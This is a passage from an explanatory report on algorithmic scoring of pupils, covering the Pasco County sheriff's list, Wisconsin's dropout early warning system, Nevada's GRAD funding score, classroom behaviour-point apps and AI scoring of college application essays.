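Dalanea Taylor, whom the office had labelled a prolific offender, and three parents of others on that list sued in March 2021. In August 2024, the judge in *Taylor v. Nocco*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left it to a trial to decide whether the visits themselves were unconstitutional.

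The two sides settled that December, on the eve of the trial, for $105,000. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), published by the plaintiffs' law firm, describes the settlement as an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) supports a narrower reading. It records that checks at the plaintiffs' homes, some of them at night, went beyond the right anyone has to knock on a door and interfered with family life, but also that the sheriff "denies liability". None of this concerns the school list. The sheriff promised not to resume ranking prolific offenders and visiting them repeatedly without suspicion, which would not stop his office from making a new list of pupils.

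The US Department of Justice reached its own settlement with the school district over the treatment of disabled pupils. The department's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with Florida School District to Protect Civil Rights* reports that investigators found the district routinely suspended pupils or called the police over behaviour related to a disability. A coalition that had campaigned against the sheriff's programme welcomed the settlement but acknowledged, in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*, that the settlement did not directly address the programme.

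Only one court case dealt directly with the school list, and it was about public records. The Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a civil-rights group, had asked for anonymised data on both programmes, including each listed pupil's race, disability, school and scores. In its *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), the group said the sheriff's office had refused, although the office had already handed over school officers' "contact sheets" about some listed children.

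The sheriff's office released the records after it ended the programme. In *Cair Florida, Inc. v. Nocco, Sheriff of Pasco County* (2025), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal ruled that the office's earlier refusal to release them was unlawful and that the sheriff must pay CAIR Florida's legal fees. The court did not decide whether the list itself was legal. The released data could show whether the office listed Black or disabled pupils more often than others. But the data do not include names, so nobody outside the office can find out how many of the 420 listed pupils later committed crimes.

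## Wisconsin's dropout scores

The marks and absences on the Pasco County list came from the school district's early warning system. Wisconsin ran one statewide from 2012 to 2023. Researchers later compared its predictions with who graduated, a check the Pasco sheriff's office does not appear to have made.

In 2011 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction requested $20 million in grants for struggling districts, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding over two years, including the grants. The department then turned to prediction, and in 2012 it began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS. Wisconsin had some of the widest racial gaps in the country, and officials hoped to close them by identifying future dropouts as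 early as sixth grade.

### From school records to a coloured label

DEWS scored every pupil in grades six to nine, about 225,000 children in roughly 1,000 schools, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015). The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide for school staff, lists the main inputs, all from the previous school year:

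- attendance;
- days out of school for suspension or expulsion;
- moves between schools or districts;
- results on the state's English and maths tests.

The models also used the pupil's school and demographic details, including race, sex and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation led from the University of California, Berkeley, counts more than 40 inputs. Some describe the school, such as its size and the share of pupils who are not White.

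Each year the department trained new models on five earlier year groups whose graduation results it already had, so the models always learned from much older pupils. The scores for eighth-graders in 2020–21 came from models trained on children who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

The score ran from 0 to 100 and was supposed to be the pupil's percentage chance of finishing high school within four years. The software compared it with a cut-off of 78.5, allowing a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A pupil with 75 was "high risk" because adding 3 points still left the score below the cut-off. A pupil with 82 was "low risk" because subtracting 3 points still left it above, and a pupil with 77 was "moderate" because the cut-off fell within the margin of error. Each year about 11 percent of pupils were high risk and 6 percent moderate.

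The word "high" is easy to misread because the department chose 78.5 to balance the number of pupils in each group. The system estimated that a pupil with a score of 75 had a three in four chance of graduating on time.

Twice a year, staff could see a list of pupils on a state website, with a green, yellow or red label beside each name. Each pupil's page showed separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, school moves and tests. Missing up to 12 days a year counted as low risk for attendance, so a pupil who missed three days every quarter was low risk in Wisconsin but would have been "at risk" in Pasco County.

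The department advised staff to treat the score as a starting point and check it against newer local information. That was sensible, because some of the data was old. Schools did not give the state tests in spring 2020, so the next year's dropout scores for eighth-graders relied on tests they had taken in sixth grade.

### How well the scores ranked pupils

Perdomo, Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe obtained the state's records on about 215,000 eighth-graders and checked which of them had graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk pupils had, along with 83 percent of the moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 percent of the high-risk ones. Applied to 1,000 pupils, these figures give roughly the following:

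| Label | Pupils | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |

A pupil labelled high-risk (red) was about ten times as likely as one labelled low-risk (green) to miss graduating on time. Red labels went to 11 percent of pupils, including about half of those who didn't finish. But more than a third of those who didn't finish had a green label, which gave staff a reason not to worry about them.

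The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, described the same record as a failure, reporting that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. That is harsh, because a red label meant a less than 78.5 percent chance of graduating, which is very different from a prediction of failure. But a teacher who saw "high risk" in red could easily have read it the way The Markup did.

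The scores were also too low. The department told staff that a score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that about 80 percent of non-White pupils with that score graduated on time, and an even larger share of White pupils did. Pupils with higher scores were still generally more likely to graduate on time, but staff who took the scores literally would have underestimated almost every pupil's chance of doing so.

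### Two kinds of error by race

According to The Markup, the predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils, and the state had known since 2021 that they were unfair. Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, that the scores were too low for everyone but furthest off for White pupils. A White pupil with a score of about 35 and a non-White pupil with about 60 were equally likely to graduate, so a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupil first.

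The likeliest explanation is that the two count different errors. Suppose that 1,000 White and 1,000 Black pupils graduate at the rates Wisconsin recorded in 2022, 94 and 71 percent. The rest of this table is invented:

| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 710 |
| Get a high-risk label | 60 | 400 |
| Get the label but graduate on time | 45 | 240 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 75 percent | 60 percent |
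| Share of future graduates who get the label | 5 percent | 34 percent |

Here a label is more often wrong for White pupils, but among pupils who will graduate, Black pupils are about seven times as likely to get one. Black pupils in Wisconsin could be harmed in two ways, because more of their future graduates were labelled red and those who did need help had lower priority for it.

Using race as an input caused the most anger. The department's guide said demographic details helped to compare each pupil with the most similar earlier pupils. Two children at the same school with the same attendance and test results could get different scores because one was Black. Its separate guide on acting on the scores didn't mention that race, sex or lunch subsidies were among the inputs, so a counsellor couldn't tell how much of a red label came from anything the pupil had done.

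Abigail Swetz, the department's spokesperson, told The Markup that the analysis wasn't racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," she said. She said the education system was systemically racist, which was why the department needed tools like DEWS. When the reporters sent further questions, she said they had a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the system but did not explain what they had misunderstood.

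Swetz had a point, since a forecast that ignores race could understate how much help Black pupils need. That is a reasonable argument for using race to decide where money goes, but a much weaker one for showing the result next to a child's name to teachers who don't know what went into it.

### Did the label help anyone graduate?

In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, the department also defended the system as a way to "change course in the present". Perdomo and colleagues tested whether it did by comparing pupils just either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. A pupil whose score plus margin came to 78.4 was labelled high risk, and a pupil at 78.6 was labelled moderate risk. Pupils that close together are practically alike, so if those just below the line graduated more often, the extra attention that came with the label would be the likely reason.

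Researchers compared 1,888 pupils who scored within one point of the line between moderate and high risk, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Pupils with the high-risk label graduated at a rate 4.8 percentage points higher than those without it. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from minus 2 to almost 12 points. At the line between low and moderate risk, the gain was 2.2 points, with a range from about minus 3 to 7.

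The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported in April 2023 that DEWS had no effect on graduation for high-risk pupils. The September version of the paper concludes more cautiously that the label may have helped, but that the data can't rule out no effect. A gain of 4.8 points across all high-risk pupils would mean about 340 more on-time graduates each year. To detect a gain of that size reliably, the study would have needed roughly four times as many pupils near the cutoff for the high-risk label.

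The comparison also suggests that the red label didn't do much harm near the cut-off by discouraging children or lowering teachers' expectations, because pupils just below the line didn't graduate less often than those just above it. But few pupils knew about their labels, and the comparison can't show how the label affected children far below the cut-off, such as a child with a score of 30. It also can't detect the effect of help that a school gave to everyone with a low score regardless of the colour.

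Nobody knows what help the labels led to. The department recommended starting with high-risk pupils, trained staff around the state, and suggested, for example, that schools work on attendance with a high-risk pupil who was often absent. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department did not prescribe what schools should do with the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

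Some schools used the scores poorly. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A child could score low because of poor test results and two changes of school, neither of which is a sign of violence.

Other early warning systems have done slightly better in randomised trials. In a 2014 trial that Perdomo and colleagues describe, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chosen at random, adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low average marks. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that fewer pupils failed a course. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether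 more pupils graduated.

### Is a score for each child necessary?

The number of extra graduates depends on how many pupils get help and how much the help raises each one's chances. A better model can only change who gets help. If the help doesn't work, DEWS could rank pupils perfectly for ten years without producing any extra graduates.

Perdomo and colleagues also argued that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores to direct help, even when the help works. They trained two models on the same pupils. One used all the data, including the child's race, attendance and test scores. The other used only facts about the school and district, such as spending per pupil, average maths scores and local income, so it gave every child in the same year at the same school the same score. They then took the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk, from about 40,000 pupils not used in training.

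| | Individual model | School model |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61 percent | 68 percent |
| Attendance | 88 percent | 91 percent |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boys | 63 percent | 52.5 percent |

The individual model found pupils at greater risk. But a programme that raised any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, about the size of the DEWS estimate, would produce 220 extra graduates among 4,400 pupils from either list, because neither list contains many pupils who were almost certain to graduate anyway.

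This argument depends on the help benefiting every pupil by the same amount. If a mentor instead enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not finish to graduate, and makes no difference to the rest, the individual list would produce about 215 extra graduates and the school list 176. But the pupils on the school list were closer to passing, so the same help might enable more of them to graduate. The study had no data to settle this because the state had not recorded the help.

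The school list's main weakness is that it misses struggling children in successful schools. About 10 percent of the pupils tested were not on it, although the individual model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools have fewer struggling pupils, so their counsellors are more likely to have time for them.

A list of schools also needs no sensitive records and puts no label next to a child's name. Money sent to the listed schools can pay for things that a school can't give to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all pupils who left without a diploma. Sending money to schools like these is close to what the department had asked to do in 2011. The researchers warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and might not hold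 in a place such as New York City.

### What pupils made of it, and the end of the scores

Maurice Newton and Mia Townsend, two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee, first heard of DEWS from a reporter and later described their reaction in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023). Newton had three jobs, earned college credits and led the school's Black Student Union, but DEWS did not record such things. He wrote that the words "high risk" don't motivate anybody to graduate. He also said that he and his friend Townsend had "proved the algorithm wrong". About 70 percent of pupils with a red label graduated on time, so no single pupil could prove it wrong by graduating, though few people would guess that figure from the label.

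Adults also misjudge pupils when no software is involved. Townsend said that after she had a hard year, her counsellor wouldn't recommend her for advanced classes. Newton encouraged her to try them anyway, and she enjoyed them.

Staff in the Cudahy district didn't know about the predictions when The Markup first contacted them, and said their counsellors were "excited about this resource". After reading the findings, the superintendent, Tina Owen-Moore, wrote, "That certainly changes my perspective!!"

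On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the scores from its website, along with those of a related system that predicted readiness for college and work. It told districts that this was a "pause" while it explored tools that better met schools' needs, and gave no opinion on the criticism. Its notice that it was "evaluating the future" of the systems was still up in August 2026, with no replacement announced. Schools are supposed to use local data in the meantime.

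### Nevada: a score that decides who brings money

While Wisconsin was withdrawing its scores, Nevada became the first state to use a company's graduation score to distribute school funding. Nevada adds money to a school's budget for each "at-risk" pupil, and it used to count every pupil who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches as at-risk. The Commission on School Funding (2024), which advises the state, called that measure overly broad. About 82 percent of Nevada's pupils qualify, so the measure barely distinguishes one school from another.

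The law now defines at-risk pupils as the 20% who most need extra help to graduate. The state identifies them by their GRAD score, calculated by Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software holds the school records of every Nevada district. According to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state, a machine-learning program analyses about 70 facts about each pupil, including marks, attendance, behaviour and home life. The score runs from 50 to 150 and can change daily (Education Week, 2024). The state takes a snapshot on 1 October, and the pupils in the lowest-scoring 20% count towards the following year's budget. The count leaves out pupils with disabilities or limited English because their schools already get other funding for them.

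Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show what happened:

| | 2022–23, lunch measure | 2023–24, GRAD score | 2024–25, GRAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 271,618 pupils, $66.9m | 63,049 pupils, $197.8m | 60,727 pupils, $200.1m |
| Clark (Las Vegas) | 214,782 pupils, $51.8m | 52,655 pupils, $165.3m | 52,804 pupils, $174.0m |
| Washoe (Reno) | 17,991 pupils, $4.3m | 4,912 pupils, $15.4m | 3,147 pupils, $10.4m |
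| Elko | 2,332 pupils, $1.6m | 361 pupils, $1.1m | 281 pupils, $0.9m |

News coverage focused on the 77 percent fall in the number of at-risk pupils. But total funding roughly tripled, and the amount for each at-risk pupil rose from about $246 to $3,138. Most districts gained money, although Elko lost over 40 percent in two years. The case for the change is that $3,138 could pay for regular tutoring, while $246 could not.

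Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns for school funding, argued that the state had chosen the score to shrink the list. It testified that Infinite Campus had promoted the score as something a customer could adjust to the number of pupils it wanted to serve (Educate Nevada Now, 2024). Any score with a cut-off can be adjusted in this way, and a state with limited money has to stop somewhere. The stronger criticism is that the count no longer depends on how many pupils are in need. A fifth of Nevada's pupils would still count as at risk if every child became more likely to graduate, or if a recession made things worse for everyone.

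### Unstable money for districts

The statewide total hardly changed between the first two counts, but Tanner and colleagues found that 47 percent of the at-risk pupils in the first count had left the category a year later and almost as many new ones had replaced them. Some of those who left had moved away or finished school, but 27 percent of the original group left because their scores had changed. If the state had instead counted pupils whose families receive public assistance, only 12 percent would have left because their status changed.

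By October of the year the money arrived, nearly half the pupils whose at-risk status had generated it no longer qualified. Washoe lost $5 million in a year, a third of its at-risk funding, though it still had more than twice as much as under the old measure. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, had sharper swings. Futuro Academy went from 40 at-risk pupils to 2, and its at-risk funding fell from about $125,500 to $6,600. Democracy Prep went from 194 to 496 and gained about $1 million. Unless the pupils at these schools changed drastically in a year, the cause was probably the score or the records it was based on.

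Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* argues that this punishes success, since a pupil who improves with extra help no longer brings in the money that paid for it. Targeting is also meant to move money to the children who need it most now, but a school hires a tutor for at least a year and can't easily hire one for 40 percent of a full-time job.

Pupils can't easily check their scores, either. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the algorithm is secret and that its inputs include immigrant status and changes of home address.

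Tanner and colleagues found that 46 percent of Black pupils were at risk by this measure, compared with 23 percent of Hispanic and 9 percent of White pupils. In Wisconsin, a similar gap meant that Black pupils got more red labels but no guaranteed help. In Nevada, the gap brings more money to the schools Black pupils attend, so it may benefit them if the schools spend the money on them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the GRAD score predicts graduation in Nevada. Tanner and colleagues showed that at-risk pupils do much worse on state tests, with 60 percent at the lowest level in English compared with 26 percent of others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score already includes academic performance. They also argue that the score targets need better than broader measures, but they explicitly assume that the algorithm is accurate. The state can now check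 the score against graduation records, because pupils who were in ninth grade at the first count in October 2022 were due to graduate in 2026.

The same study did find one kind of help that worked, Nevada's extra support for its lowest-rated schools. This support raised maths and English results in Clark County, although by less for at-risk pupils than for their classmates. The state chose those schools by their overall performance, much as Perdomo and colleagues proposed for Wisconsin.

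### What Nevada has done since

In March 2024 the Commission on School Funding voted to take the one-fifth rule out of the law and let the State Board of Education decide every two years how many pupils should qualify, but the rule stayed because only the legislature can change it. In 2025 a subcommittee of the board compared the score with simpler measures, such as chronic absence and family receipt of public assistance. That November the commission heard that counting pupils whose families receive public assistance would cover about 140,000 pupils instead of 60,000 (Commission on School Funding, 2025). With the same total budget, each pupil would bring in less than half as much funding.

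According to Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025), the subcommittee was still working on a new definition in October 2025. The state was still using the GRAD score in December. Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026), slides from a meeting in May 2026, listed the one-fifth rule among four possible topics for new legislation. The commission may request only one bill per regular session. The Nevada Independent's *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (2026) reported that by the end of November the state's funding debate had moved on to falling enrolment, which was causing teachers to lose their jobs.

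## Scoring character from classroom points and application essays

ClassDojo shows each child on the class dashboard as a cartoon monster with a green or red points label. Statistical models produced the dropout scores in Wisconsin and Nevada, but in ClassDojo teachers judge what they see and enter each point themselves. The software then adds up, displays and shares the points.

Lu, Marcu and colleagues (2021), in *Coding Bias in the Use of Behavior Management Technologies*, describe the app as it worked in 2020. It came with default behaviours, such as "working hard" on the positive side and "off task" under "needs work". Teachers could add their own and make each worth up to five points, positive or negative. When a teacher tapped a child's monster and chose a behaviour, the app played a pleasant "ding" or a harsh "dang" and notified the parents. It also turned the week's points into a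 chart for each child and for the class.

ClassDojo's *Built for better behavior management* says that teachers and families in 90 percent of US schools use the app. That could be true with only one teacher per school using it, and some teachers may use it only to message parents. The company has added an AI assistant, Sidekick, which it describes as suggesting feedback and reminders to teachers, not as awarding points. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) notes that ClassDojo isn't AI in the way that emotion recognition is, but that its records could help train such systems. A model trained on the points teachers award would learn to imitate the teachers, including their mistakes.

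Tes, which owns the British app Class Charts, advertises that staff can record behaviour in two clicks and that the software can draw up seating plans that separate bad influences. It also advertises that the software can create detentions automatically from recorded incidents, so a pupil may be punished without anyone separately deciding on it. One English mother of two complained of 22 emails about sanctions in a single day, according to Education Uncovered's *parent complains about 22 emails in a single day*. She said the running commentary on her children was harming family life and her relationship with the school.

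### What the total leaves out

Lu and colleagues interviewed 20 US teachers about ClassDojo. A chemistry teacher said that a point lost for "being disrespectful" could mean a child had called somebody a name or thrown a chair. A teacher of the youngest pupils said that children who can't focus have often slept or eaten badly, which the app does nothing to fix. Another objected to taking points from children she suspected had attention disorders when they talked out of turn, because they couldn't help it.

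Totals also hide the children whom teachers rarely notice. Suppose each tap is worth one point, and in one week a loud boy gains 30 points and loses 10, while a quiet girl gains two and loses none. Her record is 100 percent positive and his is 75 percent, but the teacher has recorded something about him 20 times as often. One teacher admitted she sometimes overlooked quiet children. Another said a pupil could look "awesome" on the app and still need help.

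Some teachers used the records to help pupils. One who worked with disabled pupils went through their points with them and adjusted their goals. Another said that finding a strategy for a struggling child was the whole purpose of the data, but that teachers often skipped this step because it takes much more work than recording points.

### Do Black pupils lose more points?

ClassDojo points probably differ by race, but nobody appears to have published a count. Several school administrators in Jefferson County, Kentucky, told Coda Story that they didn't know how the points broke down by race but would like to. In the interviews by Lu and colleagues, a White teacher thought that Black boys who were louder got more negative attention, and another teacher said she had seen colleagues target Black and brown children. The 20 teachers had volunteered and the researchers had asked them about bias,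 so their accounts don't show how common this is.

Referrals to the principal's office are the closest thing to classroom points that researchers have counted. *Discipline Beyond Suspensions* (Lee, Liu and Penner, 2026) covers two years in a southern US district of about 70,000 pupils. Black pupils made up 42 percent of the district but 62 percent of those referred at least once. Overall, 24 percent of pupils were referred, so the rate was about 35 percent for Black pupils and 16 percent for everyone else.

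These figures can't separate pupils' behaviour from teachers' perceptions of it, but an experiment by the sociologist Jayanti Owens held the behaviour constant. She showed more than 1,300 teachers videos of teenage actors of different races slamming a door, texting during a test or crumpling a test booklet in the same way. Teachers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to say they would send a Black boy to the office than a White boy, according to the National Education Association, a teachers' union.

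A gap of that size matters more when software adds up the points. If a teacher takes a point for 30 percent of a White boy's minor disruptions and 36.6 percent of a Black boy's, and each boy disrupts 300 times in a year, the White boy loses 90 points and the Black boy about 110. The Black boy will look worse behaved to anyone who reads the totals.

Racial differences in punishment after a referral depended on the offence. According to FutureEd's summary of the district study, Black pupils were 2.5 percentage points more likely than White pupils in the same fight to get an out-of-school suspension, and nearly three times as likely to have a school police officer involved. For other offences, such as disrupting class, administrators treated referred Black and White pupils much the same. So most of the gap in everyday discipline came from teachers' decisions about whom to refer, which are much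 like decisions to take away a point.

A behaviour app could help reveal unequal punishment. In 2019 Tennessee cited two schools in Ripley for punishing Black and disabled pupils disproportionately. Undark's *In Tennessee, an Experiment to Manage Behavior with an App* (2022) describes how the district adopted BehaviorFlip, in which any adult from the principal to a cafeteria aide could log a conflict and note whether they had resolved it. Administrators could look for patterns among teachers as well as pupils, which is the most useful thing such an app can do.

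At a meeting in January 2020, an assistant superintendent asked principals to check for incidents recorded as several suspensions. She said they would be "shocked at how much you can bring these numbers down". Correcting a double count is fair, but it doesn't change how anyone treats a child. She also urged them to make more use of a new process called the Zone, in which a staff member worked with pupils on anger and other difficulties. The Zone didn't automatically count as an in-school suspension. It may have been much better for the pupils than suspension, but the figures would have improved even if it wasn't.

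### Do points improve behaviour?

*Classroom behavior management apps*, a Boston College research project description, reports a "dearth of research" on these apps. The most favourable evidence concerns Kickboard, a paid rival to ClassDojo. *The Effects of a Positive Behavior Interventions and Supports (PBIS) Data Platform* (Barrett and Harris, 2018) compared 70 Louisiana schools before and after they adopted Kickboard, and subtracted the change among similar pupils at schools that never did. Suspensions fell by 0.14 to 0.38 per pupil per year, or 26 to 72 percent of the earlier level.

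That is a large effect, and Kickboard partly funded the study. The main doubt is whether these schools also decided to suspend fewer pupils for the same behaviour. Barrett and Harris checked this by looking at suspensions for violent offences, which schools usually punish whatever their policy. These suspensions fell clearly only in the third year, and the result did not hold up well in a smaller sample of schools. Schools that used Kickboard heavily did no better than schools that used it lightly, which is odd if the software was responsible. Kickboard probably helped some schools that were already trying to change.

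Psychologists also disagree about how rewards affect children's motivation. Barrett and Harris cite a 2001 review of 128 experiments, which concluded that expected tangible rewards make people, especially children, less interested in things they already enjoy. A point for reading might therefore put off a child who loves books, but not one who has no interest in reading. Other researchers reply that rewards need not reduce interest if teachers use them well.

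Kickboard's ready-made list goes beyond conduct and includes "kindness", "love of learning" and "perseverance/resilience". A pupil's total for perseverance depends heavily on the school, so it isn't a straightforward measurement of character and can't be compared with a total from another school. The average teacher logged in 89 times in the first year, about once every other school day. The company recommends three positive marks for each negative one, yet about 30 percent of schools gave more negative marks than positive. Teachers also added their own categories, until there were more than 400,000.

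### Why a good question gives a bad ranking

Psychologists who study character have warned about such comparisons for years. Angela Duckworth, of the University of Pennsylvania, popularised the term "grit" for passion and perseverance in pursuing long-term goals. When American policymakers were keen to have schools build such qualities, *Measurement Matters* (Duckworth and Yeager, 2015) reviewed the ways of measuring them. It concluded that schools should not use any of these measures for high-stakes purposes, because "perfectly unbiased, unfakeable, and error-free measures are an ideal, not a reality" (quoted in Education Week (2015)). The American Educational Research Association's *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students' "Non-Cognitive" Skills* (2015) listed uses that call for caution, including evaluating teachers and diagnosing children as lacking in character.

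One reason is that people fake their answers. Duckworth said in a public radio interview published by KUER (2015) that educators might push pupils to misrepresent themselves so that the school looked better. The other reason, reference bias, is harder to spot because it affects honest answers too. It arises because pupils judge themselves by the standards of the people around them.

Suppose three pupils at each of two schools rate how hard they work on a scale from 1 to 5. All six answer honestly, and each compares herself with her classmates.

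| | North School | South School |
|---|---|---|
| Works least | 15 minutes of homework, rating 2 | 60 minutes, rating 2 |
| In the middle | 30 minutes, rating 3 | 120 minutes, rating 3 |
| Works most | 60 minutes, rating 4 | 180 minutes, rating 4 |
| Average | 35 minutes, rating 3 | 120 minutes, rating 3 |

Within each school the ratings put the pupils in the right order, so a researcher who tested the question at either one would think it worked. But the ratings can't be used to compare the schools, because South's pupils do more than three times as much homework and get the same average rating. Two girls who both do an hour a night rate themselves 4 and 2. If South's teachers persuaded pupils to do more homework and expect more of themselves, the school's ratings could even fall.

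Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, found this pattern in three studies with 229,685 pupils:

- Among 206,589 pupils in their final year at 562 Mexican high schools, those with better marks rated themselves higher in grit, but those whose schoolmates had better marks rated themselves lower. The researchers compared two year groups at the same school, so differences between schools can't explain this.
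- Among 21,818 pupils in one US district, classmates' marks had the same effect, while the marks of pupils who shared none of their classes had none. Pupils with high-achieving classmates also thought that "a lot of homework" meant more hours.
- Among 1,278 final-year pupils at 15 US charter schools, those who rated themselves higher in grit than their schoolmates did were more likely to finish college. But schools with higher average ratings had lower college graduation rates.

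In the charter schools, 802 pupils also did a computer task in which they could practise easy subtraction or switch to Tetris and videos. Pupils who did more sums were more likely to finish college, and so were those from schools where pupils did more sums on average. Fifteen schools is a small sample, but the contrast between the questionnaire and the task is what reference bias would produce.

For one child the effect is fairly small. A pupil whose peers do one standard deviation better than average would rate herself 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower. That would move a pupil in the middle of a ranking of 100 to between 54th and 58th place. The effect distorts school averages more, because they often differ only slightly.

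Lira and colleagues think that trained observers who have seen hundreds of children may have a wider frame of reference. They cite evidence that teachers' ratings predict a child's future better than the child's own or the parents'. This evidence supports asking teachers for ratings more than it supports adding up the points they give in class. Unlike a points total, a rating that a teacher considers for ten minutes at the end of term can allow for a bad month at home. Teachers' standards also differ between schools, as Kickboard's lopsided schools suggest.

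### Character in 150 words

A team that again included Duckworth tried using software to judge people's writing, rather than questionnaires in which people judge themselves. For *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) obtained 309,594 applications to US universities from 2008–09, each with an essay of up to 150 words about an activity or a job.

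Research assistants read 3,131 of the essays and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities. Thirty-six admissions officers did the same, with two reading each essay. The team used these marks to train versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to estimate how likely a reader was to see each quality. The table shows how closely the readers agreed with one another and how closely the software's estimates matched their marks, where 0 is roughly chance and 1 is complete agreement.

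| Quality | Two research assistants | Software and research assistants | Two admissions officers | Software and admissions officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose (wanting to help others) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Teamwork | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Perseverance | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
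| Intrinsic motivation (enjoying the activity) | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Goal pursuit | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The officers' column is surprising because two people who read applications for a living could barely agree on whether an essay showed perseverance. The officers had much less training for this task than the assistants, and their universities may value different things. Software can agree with officers better than they agree with one another because each officer's mark combines a shared idea of perseverance with personal quirks, and a model trained on many officers' marks mostly learns the shared idea.

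This is a good argument for the software, since the alternative is a hurried and inconsistent reader. Lira and colleagues add that colleges have abused vague judgments of character before. A century ago, after its tests had let in a growing number of Jewish students, Columbia University began to ask for a personal essay, which officers read for "good character". Colleges didn't have to explain these judgments, so they could use them to keep out qualified Jewish applicants. Seven separate scores are much easier to audit than a vague judgment of character.

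In the audit, differences between groups of applicants, such as those by race, sex or parents' education, averaged only 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations on the seven qualities, compared with 0.38 on standardised tests. The largest exception was that women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on prosocial purpose, as they also did with human readers. The software's scores matched people's about equally well across groups.

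Some ways of scoring essays are less even. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, by Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), analysed 60,000 applications to the University of California and found that essay content was more closely tied to family income than SAT scores were. The essays were longer, and the software identified topics and style on its own instead of copying human ratings. A college that used a model to pick out successful applicants' essays could easily end up selecting for income.

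### Did the scores predict anything?

About 78 percent of the students graduated within six years. Given one student who graduated and one who didn't, someone using the seven scores could identify the graduate 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Strangers were about as accurate at spotting readers whose minds had wandered. The human ratings predicted graduation no better than the software's scores, so the limit is mostly in the essays, not the software.

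Most of the qualities still helped slightly to predict graduation after the researchers controlled for test scores, activities and background. Prosocial purpose was the most predictive quality in the models trained on admissions officers' ratings. For a student with a 78 percent chance of graduating, a prosocial purpose score one standard deviation higher was associated with a chance of just under 80 percent, compared with 84 percent for an equal increase in test scores.

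These are averages over hundreds of thousands of people, and they are a poor guide to any one of them. Students leave college because they run out of money or feel out of place, which can't be predicted from an essay about the swimming team. Human readers also found perseverance in only about one essay in five. An applicant who had plenty of it but wrote about how much she enjoyed choir would get a low score, because the software rates only the essay. This gap between the text and the person is a problem of construct validity, and it would remain even if the software agreed perfectly with human readers.

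### Would it work in a school?

The applicants were nearly adults and already heading for university, while most ClassDojo pupils are in elementary or middle school. A seven-year-old's writing would mainly show how well she can write, and a judgment of her perseverance might be out of date within months.

The applicants also did not know that software would score them, and were trying to impress a human reader. The models gave higher leadership scores to essays with words such as "president", "leader" and "captain", and applicants who knew that could add them. If 20 of 100 essays show perseverance and half of the other applicants ask a chatbot to add some, 60 essays will show it, but only a third of those would have done so without help. Lira and colleagues make the same point and expect richer applicants to be better at gaming the scores.

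They also found that their software rated a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter as very strong evidence of wanting to help others. Today's language models would not make that mistake and would generally interpret essays much better than RoBERTa, but better interpretation can't establish whether the applicant really went to the shelter or wrote the sentence.

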